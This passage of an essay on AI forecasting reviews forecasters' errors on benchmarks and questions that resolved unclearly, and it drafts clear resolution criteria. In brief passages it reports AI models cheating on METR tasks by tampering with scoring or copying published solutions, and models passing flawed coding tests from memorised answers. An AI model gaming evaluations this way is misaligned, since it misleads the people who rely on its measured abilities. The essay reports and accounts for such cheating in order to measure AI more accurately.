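All four AI results from the 2022 tournament were above the forecasters' medians. If the medians were unbiased and the errors independent, this would happen one time in 16, or about 6%. If the errors instead followed a bell curve with a correlation of 0.7 between them, it would happen about 27% of the time. Four underestimates in one tournament are therefore weak evidence that forecasters are biased.

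The objection is weaker when the errors span several years. Forecasters underestimated MATH scores in 2021, and LEAP's panel, a different group predicting a different test, underestimated FrontierMath scores in 2025, after there had been time to learn from the earlier mistakes. But both errors may partly reflect the same unexpected success of large language models, so they aren't fully independent either.

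Open Philanthropy cites a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus that found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters tended to expect too much progress rather than too little.

### Adoption and economic effects

Outside benchmarks, the errors went in both directions. AI Digest's respondents expected far too little revenue and too much public concern. Some of those who forecast the most concern had expected job losses to alarm people. Todd writes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now. Raising every AI forecast to correct for the benchmark errors would have improved the revenue forecasts but worsened the forecasts of public concern.

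Epoch AI suggests that respondents had less good data to extrapolate from for real-world effects than for benchmarks. Adoption also depends on things that a better model doesn't change, such as regulation and manufacturing. These can make a forecaster expect slower change than the experts do.

Mayland, for example, forecast self-driving taxis' share of US ride-hailing trips by assuming it would double every year from about 0.27% at the end of 2024, which gives 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. The median expert forecast for 2027 was 7.3%, more than three times his figure. Mayland thought the experts had linked the spread of the cars too closely to progress in AI and paid too little attention to the work of expanding from city to city. He acknowledged that a serious accident could lead to new restrictions, and that a single year without growth would halve all his later figures. But his forecast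 would be far too low if Tesla turned many of the cars it has already sold into driverless taxis almost at once.

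## AI questions that resolved badly or not at all

Some results in the previous sections depend on decisions that organisers made after forecasts were in. These decisions were usually needed because a company had changed its test, the question had not said how to run the test, or nobody could give an answer by the deadline. In one well-known case, the criteria have slowly become a worse measure of the idea in the question's title.

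### OpenAI's risk categories

AI Digest's survey asked whether OpenAI would report, by 31 December 2025, a system with a "pre-mitigation score of High or higher" on persuasion. Pre-mitigation means before the company adds safeguards. Another question asked the same about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. In April 2025, while both questions were open, OpenAI replaced the framework that defined these scores. The new version tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, but not persuasion.

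In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) announced in May that the questions on CBRN and persuasion would resolve as ambiguous. The questions on cybersecurity and autonomy could be resolved only because two OpenAI systems had reached the required level before the standards changed. By the end of the year, the organisers had resolved the CBRN question as yes after all, but not the persuasion question. Epoch AI explains that GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old CBRN standard, which was to give meaningful help to anyone with basic training in a relevant field.

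Read literally, the persuasion question should have resolved no, because OpenAI reported no such score by the deadline. Annulling it was also reasonable, since respondents were trying to predict how persuasive AI would become, not whether OpenAI would keep the category. All three rulings on the CBRN question were defensible. The organisers could accept the new biological and chemical category as a successor, insist on the score named in the question, or decide that the two were too different to compare. The question needed a sentence explaining how it would resolve if OpenAI changed its framework.

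The respondents' measured accuracy depends on the CBRN ruling. Because that question resolved yes, their median forecasts on the three resolved questions have an average Brier score of 0.26. If it had resolved no, the average would have been 0.12. If the organisers had annulled it, the average for the other two would have been 0.14.

Two sites can also treat the same wording differently. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* still showed a 10% forecast for CBRN and no resolution in July 2026, months after AI Digest had resolved its version yes.

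The survey's revenue question had a similar problem. It asked for the combined "publicly reported annualized revenues" of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The organisers had chosen companies that only did AI so that nobody would have to separate AI revenue from other revenue. Then xAI bought the social network X, and the question had no rule about mergers to settle whether X's revenue counted. Binksmith and colleagues decided to estimate xAI's AI revenue and leave out the rest, which fits the question's purpose but not its wording.

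### Benchmarks that changed while questions were open

The survey's question on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, described 369 tasks, of which computer science students had completed 72.4%. The maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025 and have since rewritten a tenth of the instructions. Another tenth of the tasks use live web pages, which can change at any time. Epoch AI first reported the final score as 66.3%, then corrected it to 72.6%.

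The median forecast of 60% was lower than both figures. But a question about whether AI would match the students by the end of the year would have resolved no on the first figure and yes on the second. Neither answer would mean much, because the students took the old version of the test. Such a question has to specify the version of the test and whether later corrections count.

FrontierMath changed even more. On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that a review had found fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of these findings were probably right. A question that closed at the end of that month would have had to use scores that the benchmark's own publisher no longer trusted. The new version came out on 12 June:

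| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |

According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the ranking of models stayed similar, but all the scores were higher. The change would therefore probably not have affected a question about which company leads, but it might have affected one about reaching a particular score.

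Suppose someone had asked whether any AI would score 90% on FrontierMath Tier 4 by the end of 2026. If all 19 affected problems had wrong official answers, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on the original version, and the question could never have resolved yes. On the corrected version, GPT-6 Astra passed 90% in September. A 5% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.0025 on the original version and 0.90 on the corrected one. Either resolution is defensible if the question says only "FrontierMath Tier 4" and doesn't specify the version.

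The correction also affects how to judge the LEAP panel's FrontierMath forecasts. The panelists made them in 2025, when only the original problems existed, and the 94% score that exceeded them came after the correction. The highest possible score on the original set may have been well below 94%, so how far off the forecasts were depends partly on the correction. The panelists still underestimated AI, since they had no reason to expect so many errors in the problems and were predicting how good AI would be at solvable ones.

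### Two coding tests that lost OpenAI's support

People who report a benchmark's scores can also stop trusting it while it is still available. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from public software projects. For each one, the AI reads a description of a fault and changes the code. It solves the problem if the changed code passes hidden tests.

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and it advised other developers to do the same. Engineers had examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model could not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). One hidden test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the problem description, so many correct solutions would have failed.

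Those 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so an AI that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%. The AI Digest respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, and the result was 80.9%. If OpenAI's count is right, faulty problems may explain some of the respondents' apparent overconfidence. Epoch AI doubted that such problems had held scores down to 80%, citing analyses that put the error rate at 5% to 10%.

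The 84% isn't a strict limit, though, because models can pass a faulty test if they have seen the answer in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original solutions or problem descriptions from memory.

In the same announcement, OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on 8 July, less than five months later, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review supervised by researchers found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken overall.

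An AI that completed every sound task and no broken ones would therefore score about 70%. The record score of 80.3% equals about 587 tasks, so the best system must have passed at least 50 or so that OpenAI considers broken. This is possible because, although some faulty tests rejected good solutions, others were lax enough to pass incomplete ones.

A question about the best reported score on either test at the end of 2026 can still resolve, since anyone can run both benchmarks. But if the leading developers stop publishing results, the best reported score may stay where it was in early 2026 however much AI improves. An organiser could then use the last published score, accept a result from an outside group, or annul the question. Someone who had followed OpenAI's advice in February and rewritten a question to use SWE-bench Pro would have faced the same choice again in July.

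### One model, several scores

A harness is the software around a model during a test, including its tools, memory, prompts and number of attempts. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the AI has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the same model two very different scores:

| Harness | What the model keeps between steps | Score | Cost |
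|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes it has chosen to carry forward | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its earlier reasoning, with long conversations condensed | 99.9% | $19,000 |

A question on whether any AI would score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026 would resolve yes under one of these results and no under the other. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, because it treats all models alike. The Provider Adapter arguably better shows what the model can do with the software its developer built for it. ARC Prize ran both tests itself, so requiring an official score would not settle which result counts. A cost limit would not settle it either, because the higher score came from the cheaper run.

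Before Astra came out, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) had shown that keeping a model's reasoning and condensing long conversations made a large difference to the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored on the Standard harness with maximum reasoning.

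Even so, many news reports, including one by TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, Standard. Astra's score was almost 13 times Sol's in that comparison, but eight times Sol's when both used the Standard harness. That is still a huge improvement, but anyone extending a trend from the mismatched scores would start with too high a rate of progress.

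METR's time horizons raise a different problem. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model had cheated. The lowest estimate must come from counting those attempts as failures, and the highest from counting them as successes. The highest is at least about 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about a year and a half of progress if time horizons double every four months.

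A question on whether the time horizon would reach 24 hours in 2026 could resolve either way on these figures. The low estimate is easier to defend if the question is about completing tasks as intended. Leaving out the cheating attempts is also reasonable, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the task properly. METR also considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so a careful organiser might reject both higher figures. Without a rule on cheating, forecasters are partly guessing how METR or the organiser will classify it.

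The number of attempts caused trouble in the AI Digest survey as well. On SWE-bench Verified, Binksmith and colleagues refused to count o3's 71.7% because it was the best of five attempts, and programmers normally can't check their work against hidden tests. Epoch AI's account of the survey still lists 71.7% as the updated starting score. On RE-Bench, the machine learning test, the organisers accepted the best of 128 half-hour attempts, as long as the total cost was below that of paying a human. Each rule makes sense for its own benchmark, but a forecaster who applied either rule to the other benchmark would have started from the wrong score. The cost rule also requires information that companies may not release. The organisers marked o3's 24% on FrontierMath as unconfirmed because they could only estimate its cost.

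### Metaculus' "weakly general AI" question

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, wrote a Metaculus question that has attracted around 1,700 forecasters. An earlier version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, had a grander title and set out the criteria. A single system must be able to

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
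- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

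The system must also be "unified", so that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem. The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system or its developers credibly state that it qualifies. If people disagree, the author and two AI experts he chooses will vote.

These criteria were a sensible attempt to tie a vague idea to established tests, but some now seem easier to meet than others. The mathematics is far easier than the problems on which companies now compete. The limit on SAT exams in the training data may be harder to meet, because developers train models on enormous amounts of web text and rarely publish what it contained. An AI could solve every problem on the exam and still not qualify because of its training data.

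Strong performance on other tasks doesn't prove that a system can meet the Atari criterion. OpenAI writes that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved long-standing open problems in mathematics and beaten *Pokémon FireRed*, but neither achievement shows that it can explore 24 rooms of a different game after limited practice. Somebody has to run that test, and companies have little commercial reason to run it.

The biggest difficulty is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* describes the 2018 finals of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for conversational programs. Four judges faced four programs over four rounds, and in each round every judge questioned one program and one person for 25 minutes. A program had to fool half the judges to win silver. The 2019 contest did not use judges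 in this way, and there hasn't been another since.

When the weakly general AI question opened in January 2020, the Loebner Prize it referred to had already held its last contest. A later Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), resolved as ambiguous. The weakly general AI question is more flexible because any test "of the type" that would win the prize counts. But its criteria don't specify who should run or judge the test, or what "reliably" means.

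"Reliably" is a real problem with only four judges. If a program fools each judge independently with probability p, its chance of fooling at least two is

1 − (1 − p)⁴ − 4p(1 − p)³

If a program imitated a person perfectly, each judge would be guessing, so p would be 0.5 and the program would pass only 69% of its contests. A much weaker program that fooled each judge a quarter of the time would still pass 26%. Three passes in a row would therefore be good evidence that a program was not that weak, but even a perfect one would manage this only about a third of the time.

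The choice of judges matters too. Metaculus administrators say they interpret the criterion as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, who can keep probing any weakness they find. Such a test is much harder to pass than one that requires fooling members of the public for a few minutes. A program can also fail by showing knowledge that few people have, such as the exact population of Norway. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes a continuing disagreement over whether language models have passed the Turing test. A vote by the question's author and two experts would settle the resolution, but forecasters can't know beforehand which side the experts will take.

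### Why the date moved later

The Decoder once reported that the median forecast for weakly general AI was January 2026, down from October 2042 about a year earlier. That month passed without a resolution, and the median has recently moved later:

| Date of forecast | Median date for weakly general AI |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2027 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 |
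| July 2026 | August 2028 |

Benchmark scores rose quickly between August 2025 and July 2026, so it seems odd that people became less optimistic. But any forecast of a date should move later as time passes without the event, unless there is good news to offset the wait. At the end of August 2025, Metaculus gave a 25% chance by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. We can estimate how far waiting alone should have moved the median by spreading the probability evenly between those dates:

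1. By 26 July 2026, about 36% of the probability lay in the past.
2. The event had not happened, so only the remaining 64% still counted.
3. The new median is the point that splits this 64% in half, which is the 68th percentile of the old forecast.
4. That percentile falls in July 2029.

The actual median was August 2028, almost a year earlier than this. So the later date doesn't show that forecasters had become more pessimistic about AI since August 2025, and they may even have become more optimistic. The calculation is rough, partly because some people never update their forecasts and leave probability on dates that have passed. Those old forecasts would make the median earlier, which could explain the difference even if forecasters hadn't become more optimistic.

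The criteria probably also delayed the date. A higher FrontierMath score makes the SAT criterion look easier, but it doesn't make anyone more likely to organise a contest with well-informed judges. If forecasters increasingly think AI already has most of the required abilities, the remaining uncertainty is about when someone will run the tests and whether the question's author will accept the results.

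Some evidence suggests that the type of Turing test matters to forecasters. In October 2025, the median date in Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was May 2029, 19 months after the date for weakly general AI. Anyone who decided that the Loebner criterion was nearly as strict as this longer test would have had to choose a later date for weakly general AI, even if they hadn't changed their mind about AI.

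It's hard to tell how much each explanation contributed. The median also moved by six months in each direction during 2025, so some of the change may be noise. It is misleading to quote the median, without mentioning the criteria, as the date by which people expect AI to become "weakly general".

### A mathematical proof with no verdict

In September 2026, OpenAI said it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations that describe how fluids flow. Nobody had formally validated the proof by 24 October, but Todd still counted it as a failure for forecasters who had thought a solution unlikely. On 19 November, Alexander also counted it as a failure for leading forecasters, who had given such a solution a 5% chance in 2026.

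Suppose a question asks whether AI will solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2026. If an announcement is enough, the question has already resolved yes. If the Clay Mathematics Institute has to accept the solution by the deadline, it will resolve no, because the institute waits two years before accepting one. An organiser could also wait for mathematicians to judge the proof and then resolve the question by the date OpenAI published it. The question would then stay open for years after its deadline, and its answer would depend on whether the proof is correct.

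I think the third interpretation is closest to what most people mean by "solve", since a correct proof is correct from the day it appears. But it leaves forecasters without a score for years. Including the 5% forecast in a track record now means guessing whether the proof is correct. The question should have specified whether the deadline applies to the discovery or to its acceptance.

### Scores that nobody ran or noticed

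Benchmark questions usually resolve to the best published score, which may be lower than the best score existing AI could get. AI Digest's RE-Bench question specified the original seven tasks, but the organisers resolved it using Gemini 3 Pro's score on five of them, and there was no score for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2. They could have annulled the question because nobody had met its exact terms. Using the incomplete result preserved a useful question but may have made the forecasts look more accurate than they were.

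Organisers sometimes miss a score that already exists. The survey gave 35% as the record on Cybench, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The outdated record may explain part of the respondents' 20-point error. If the survey had asked whether AI would exceed 40%, the answer would already have been yes before many of them responded.

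Companies may also publish results on their own tests instead of the benchmark a question names. In May 2025, o3 had no public Cybench score, although OpenAI had reported that it scored 58% on an internal set of similar problems, compared with 23% for o1. This was strong evidence that o3 would also beat o1 on Cybench, but it couldn't resolve a question about Cybench.

### How often AI questions fail

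Metaculus and the other platforms don't seem to publish the share of their AI questions that they annul or that forecasters dispute. In the AI Digest survey, one of the 11 questions (9%), on persuasion, got no answer. With so few questions, the underlying rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 40%.

Annulments are the most visible failures, but at least six of the 11 questions required a judgement that the wording did not settle: the two on OpenAI's risk categories and the ones on RE-Bench, OSWorld, revenue and public concern. For public concern, the answer depended on which months of polling the organisers averaged. Most of these judgements changed the answer only slightly, but the one on CBRN determined how the question resolved. The organisers were unusually careful and explained their rulings in public. Less careful organisers may have more trouble and report less of it.

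Annulling questions can also bias the record of who forecasts AI well. Developers tend to abandon a benchmark when scores are already high or when models have learned its answers. If organisers annul questions about even higher scores, people who correctly expected fast progress get no credit. When a company drops a risk category that its models were not close to reaching, annulment can instead deny credit to people who expected little change. Nobody seems to have measured which happens more often.

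## How to write one AI question that resolves clearly

An extra sentence or two in the criteria could have prevented many of the disputes in the previous section. Question writers find gaps in the criteria with the clairvoyance test, which Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* credit to Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who knew every future fact could answer it without asking what any of the words mean.

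The question "Will Waymo expand to London?" is too vague to resolve clearly. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* points out that "expand" could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, which might come months apart. Metaculus gives the example of whether an AI will show a goal that its creators did not supply. Even a clairvoyant would need to know how to tell such a goal from one the creators did supply.

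A question can pass the clairvoyance test and still be useless. For example, a clairvoyant would know how an AI would have done on a test that nobody ran, but the organiser who has to resolve the question wouldn't. Clear criteria can also measure the wrong thing. *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, an essay from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, describes a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did, but the question resolved no because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came.

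### The parts of a full question

A full question starts by defining the quantity and its units. The AI Forecasting Dictionary, a set of shared definitions from 2019, counts a job as automatable if a machine can outperform the median-skilled employee at up to 10,000 times that employee's cost. For an employee who costs $50,000 a year, the machine could cost up to $500 million a year. A forecaster who assumed the machine had to be affordable would be answering a different question.

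The writer also has to name the source and, for a benchmark, the version, because tests such as FrontierMath can change while a question is open. The writer then has to decide whether the question is about what the source will say or about the underlying fact. A question on when the World Health Organization will declare a pandemic over is about the organisation's behaviour, while a question on whether a year will be the hottest on record according to NASA is about the climate. Metaculus assumes that a question is about the underlying fact unless its author says otherwise, and if a source stops working, staff will try to find an equivalent.

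The question then sets the test conditions: the harness, the number of attempts, the spending limit and whether a person may help. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a harness can matter. An organiser can fix these conditions or accept the ones a trusted evaluator uses. Fixing them gives the organiser more control, but perhaps nobody will ever run the test exactly that way.

It also matters who may run the test. If only an independent evaluator's result counts, the answer partly depends on whether the evaluator gets access to the system. Sometimes nobody runs the test at all. Suppose someone predicted in 2000 that by 2020 an AI could reach superhuman skill at the board game Othello purely by playing against itself. Apparently nobody had bothered to build such a system by then, so the prediction would have resolved no, even though the technology very probably existed.

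The writer has to choose whether the deadline applies to a system's release or to the publication of its score. A model released in December may not get a score until February. If the score has to appear by the deadline, a single day can change the answer, as with Minerva's record on MATH. I would apply the deadline to the release and allow another six months for the score. Dates should be absolute, since "this century" or "after this question opens" may confuse someone who reads the question years later.

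A question with a numerical threshold needs a rounding rule. The record on MATH in June 2023 was 69.6%, so a question about reaching 70% by then would have resolved no on the exact figure and yes on the rounded one. If the source gives an uncertainty range, the writer should also specify whether the central estimate is enough to meet the threshold.

A rule on cheating determines whether a dishonest attempt counts as a failure or is left out of the calculation. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed because of this choice. The question also needs a rule on contamination, where a model has seen the answers in training. That rule must be one that someone can apply, unlike the limit on SAT exams in Metaculus' "weakly general AI" question.

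Metaculus' *Question Template* has a place for a primary and a secondary source. The secondary source is the fallback if the primary one closes, changes its method or publishes nothing. It should measure nearly the same thing as the primary source, or switching to it will change the question.

If the fallback fails too, the organiser can resolve the question as no or annul it. Resolving it as no is unfair to people who correctly expected the AI to succeed. Annulment also has drawbacks. If it replaces every no, people have an incentive to forecast 99% whatever they believe, because they get no score if the event doesn't happen. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts the historical share of annulled questions on Metaculus at about 8% across all subjects.

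Finally, someone must have the authority to decide unclear cases. Rethink Priorities describes a bet from 2016 on whether restaurants would regularly sell cultured meat for under $100. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as selling regularly, and an arbiter had to decide. Metaculus reserves this power for its staff or an outside body, and tells writers not to give it to themselves. The "weakly general AI" question breaks this rule because its author has a vote. Staff usually reject any question that would take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve.

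Metaculus also discourages questions that depend on someone saying particular words, because people under pressure often use vague language. The persuasion tournament's question on whether Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence exists has this weakness.

### Shared definitions and resolution councils

Settling all these points can take hours, but most of the solutions also apply to other questions. Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber of Parallel, a forecasting company, therefore worked with Metaculus users to create the Dictionary, which the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative funded. Parallel's *Scalable, collaborative resolution standards* argues that forecasting AI requires so many questions that writers need to reuse each other's work.

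Each entry in the Dictionary has a definition, examples and non-examples. For an automatable job in 2019, for instance, elevator operator is an example and ambulance driver is a non-example. A question cites a numbered version of the Dictionary so that later edits can't change the question's meaning. The writer marks any term used differently from its standard definition.

Vague terms were harder to standardise. Parallel's *Open Problems* considers giving "AGI" several numbered definitions or choosing just one. Numbered definitions are precise, but two headlines about AGI could refer to different definitions. A mistake in a shared definition also affects every question that uses it. Metaculus advises against making one question depend on another's criteria. It prefers to repeat the criteria in full, because people who reread them may notice ambiguities.

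Parallel's second proposal, the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, was a panel of volunteer AI researchers who would settle questions that no published result could answer. In the Othello case, they would have judged whether someone could have built the system with the technology of 2020. They could also have compared results across benchmarks after researchers moved to a new test. In its *AI Forecasting Resolution Council Request*, Parallel promised to tell organisers within a week whether the Council could take a case.

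The same project released 76 AI questions, some of which relied on a council. One asked whether a neural model would score at least 70% on a high school mathematics exam by 2021. It would resolve yes on any of three grounds:

- someone credibly reported such a score on a named set of problems;
- a council judged it 95% likely that a competent laboratory could build such a model if it tried;
- a council was 95% confident that a model had done something equally impressive on another benchmark.

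This solves the Othello problem, but each extra ground for resolution can only turn a no into a yes, so a forecaster who considered only the exam would underestimate the probability of a yes.

Neither proposal seems to have caught on. David Manheim, another forecasting researcher, took on further work on the Dictionary, but in October 2025 Parallel still listed the original version, 0.3.0, and warned that it was not yet stable. The Council planned a first round of about a year and does not seem to have held a second.

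Metaculus appoints its own Resolution Councils for questions that might be among the most important 1% on the site. *Long list of AI questions* includes a question on worldwide spending on AI training that would resolve to a council's best estimate in 2040.

A judge can also give a probability instead of a verdict. *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* was a prediction market whose author promised to do this if no test settled the matter. It would then resolve to the author's probability that an existing AI could have out-forecast the community with four months of engineering work. If the score is the average of the Brier scores for yes and no, weighted by that probability, forecasters do best by giving the same probability as the author, for the same reason that reporting their true beliefs gives them the best expected score on an ordinary question. The rule therefore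 rewards predicting the author's opinion, which is useful only if the author is well informed and impartial.

### Drafting a question about a week of software work

Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who expect slow AI progress should reconsider if AI systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own. A question about one week of work could provide an earlier warning. The obvious wording is

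> Will AI be able to do a week of software work by the end of 2028?

Here are two plausible outcomes that would start an argument:

- An AI builds an online shop in an afternoon that would have taken a programmer a week, but it fails at most other jobs of that length.
- An AI completes most week-long jobs, provided an engineer corrects it every few hours.

The draft doesn't say how often the AI must succeed or how much help it may have. METR's time horizon takes care of the success rate. A working week is about 40 hours, and 80% success is closer to what people mean by "able to" than 50%. This gives a second draft:

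> Will an AI system have an 80% time horizon of at least 40 hours by the end of 2028?

It can still go wrong:

- A company reports 45 hours on its own tasks, while METR estimates 20 hours for the same system.
- In February 2029, METR reports 50 hours for a system released the previous November.

The third draft names the evaluator and applies the deadline to the release:

> Will METR report an 80% time horizon of at least 40 hours for an AI system released by December 31, 2028?

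Two more problems remain:

- METR reports 25 hours if cheating counts as failure and 90 hours if it counts as success.
- METR says only that the best system's time horizon is "at least 16 hours", because it has too few longer tasks.

The last outcome is quite likely unless METR adds longer tasks. A literal reading would resolve the question as no even if AI could do months of work. The fourth draft adds a rule on cheating and a fallback:

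> By June 30, 2029, will METR have reported an 80% time horizon of at least 40 hours, counting cheating as failure, for an AI system released by December 31, 2028? If METR has no usable estimate, a panel will decide.

This would probably produce an answer, but people could still dispute it:

- METR reports 42 hours in March 2029 and corrects the figure to 37 in May.
- The best system is available only to a dozen companies, and people disagree about whether its developer has released it.

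The panel also has no standard to apply. The final version fixes these problems:

> **Will an AI system released by December 31, 2028, complete 40-hour software tasks at least 80% of the time?**
>
> **Background**
>
> METR estimates the length of task that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs. In May 2026 its highest estimate at 80% success was 3 hours 6 minutes. That figure would reach 40 hours in about July 2028 if it doubled every seven months, or in about August 2027 if it doubled every four. In 2026 METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks, so this question includes a fallback.
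>
> **Resolution criteria**
>
> 1. *Quantity.* An 80% time horizon is the length of software task, in a skilled person's working hours, that a system completes in 80% of attempts. METR's choice of tasks counts as software work.
> 2. *Source.* This question uses METR's published estimates, from whichever version of its test is current when it publishes. If METR revises an estimate, its latest figure on June 30, 2029, counts.
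> 3. *Conditions.* METR may choose the harness and the budget. Nobody may help the system during a task, and every attempt must count separately, not just the best of several.
> 4. *Tester.* METR must have run the test or checked the results itself.
> 5. *Dates.* Customers outside the developer must have been able to use the system by 23:59 UTC on December 31, 2028. A release to selected customers counts, but access only for testing does not. METR must publish its estimate by 23:59 UTC on June 30, 2029.
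> 6. *Threshold.* The question resolves Yes if METR's central estimate for any such system is at least 40 hours, without rounding. It resolves No if no estimate reaches 40 hours and METR has published estimates below 40 hours for at least two such systems released on or after July 1, 2028. A lower bound, such as "at least 16 hours", counts only if it is 40 hours or more. An estimate that METR describes as unreliable does not count.
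> 7. *Cheating.* Only estimates that treat cheating as failure count. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and copying a published solution. An estimate does not count if METR says it is invalid because models saw the solutions in training.
> 8. *Fallback.* If item 6 gives no answer, three judges will each state, by September 30, 2029, the probability that a system meeting the release rule in item 5 could have completed at least 80% of a broad set of 40-hour software tasks. They will assume one attempt at each task, no human help, no cheating and a limit of $4,000 per task. The question resolves Yes if their median probability is 80% or more, and No if it is 20% or less.
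> 9. *Annulment.* The organiser will annul the question if the median is between 20% and 80%, or if fewer than three judges are available.
> 10. *Judges.* The organiser will list three judges and two substitutes here before the question opens. They may not forecast on this question or have a financial interest in an AI developer. They will settle any dispute about these rules by majority vote.

The $4,000 limit allows $100 for each hour of human work. The limit applies only to the judges' estimate, because METR may not publish what every attempt cost. The gap between 20% and 80% prevents a guess of 51% from resolving the question as yes, although a wider gap means more annulments.

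The question could still wrongly resolve no if METR tests two systems and misses a third that would have passed. I prefer this wording to asking judges to confirm every no, because staff can check METR's figures within Metaculus' 15 minutes, while the panel could take days.

Forecasters could easily disagree about whether the threshold will be met by the deadline. The time horizon would reach 40 hours before then at either doubling rate given in the background, but LEAP's median expert did not expect even an eight-hour time horizon until 2030.

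The organiser should avoid changing a question's text once people have started forecasting. Metaculus strongly discourages edits after a question opens, and its template includes a log for recording any necessary ones. A clarification in the first few days harms few forecasters, but one made a year later could make hundreds of careful forecasts wrong.

### A question without a benchmark

The same method works for a policy milestone, such as whether the US government will nationalise an AI laboratory by the end of 2028. During a financial crisis, the government might take over General Motors, which could have a research group working on self-driving cars. That would satisfy the wording but have nothing to do with AI policy. The government might also take control of OpenAI's models by emergency order without buying any shares, and people could argue about whether that is nationalisation.

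A clearer version names the companies and the form of control:

> On December 31, 2028, will the US federal government hold more than half of the voting rights in OpenAI, in Anthropic, or in a company that has acquired most of either company's AI models? The organiser will resolve the question using official documents published by March 31, 2029. If they conflict or do not state the voting rights, the organiser will use reports from Reuters and the Associated Press, and will annul the question if those do not settle it. Control by law or contract without voting rights does not count.

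This question has no harness or cheating rule, but it still needs a quantity, a date, a source, a fallback and a decision about successor companies. It excludes an emergency order, so any readers who care more about that than about share ownership would need a separate question.

### Clear questions and relevant ones

Whether AI will cause a slow or a sudden economic takeoff is an important question but too vague to resolve. Someone could ask instead whether world output will double over a four-year period before it first doubles over a one-year period. That question is clear and still relevant, though it may take decades to resolve. A question on whether an AI will match a known *StarCraft II* system by a certain year using less than $10,000 of computing power would resolve soon, but its answer would reveal very little about the world economy.

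The final text above makes a similar compromise, because METR's tasks are only a sample of real software work. Invented numbers show what is at stake. Suppose METR might fail to measure a capable system, while a panel would be more likely to notice one but also easier to fool:

| How the question resolves | Chance of yes if AI can do the work | Chance of yes if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| METR's estimate only | 70% | 5% |
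| A panel's judgement only | 85% | 15% |

Under the strict METR rule, a yes would be 14 times as likely when AI can do the work as when it can't (0.70/0.05), but a no would be only about three times as likely when AI can't do the work as when it can (0.95/0.30). For the panel, both ratios are about 5.7. The METR rule is therefore better for someone who needs convincing evidence that AI has reached the milestone, and the panel is better for someone who wants reassurance that it hasn't.

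Writers also disagree about how much to settle in advance. *Systematizing epistemics principles for resolving forecasts* contrasts writing detailed rules at the start with stating general principles and a procedure for deciding the details later. Detailed rules can be too narrow. For example, a question on whether a numbered bill will pass the US Senate should arguably resolve yes if another bill with the same contents passes, but under a literal reading it would resolve no. General principles avoid this problem, but forecasters then have to predict how the judges will apply them.

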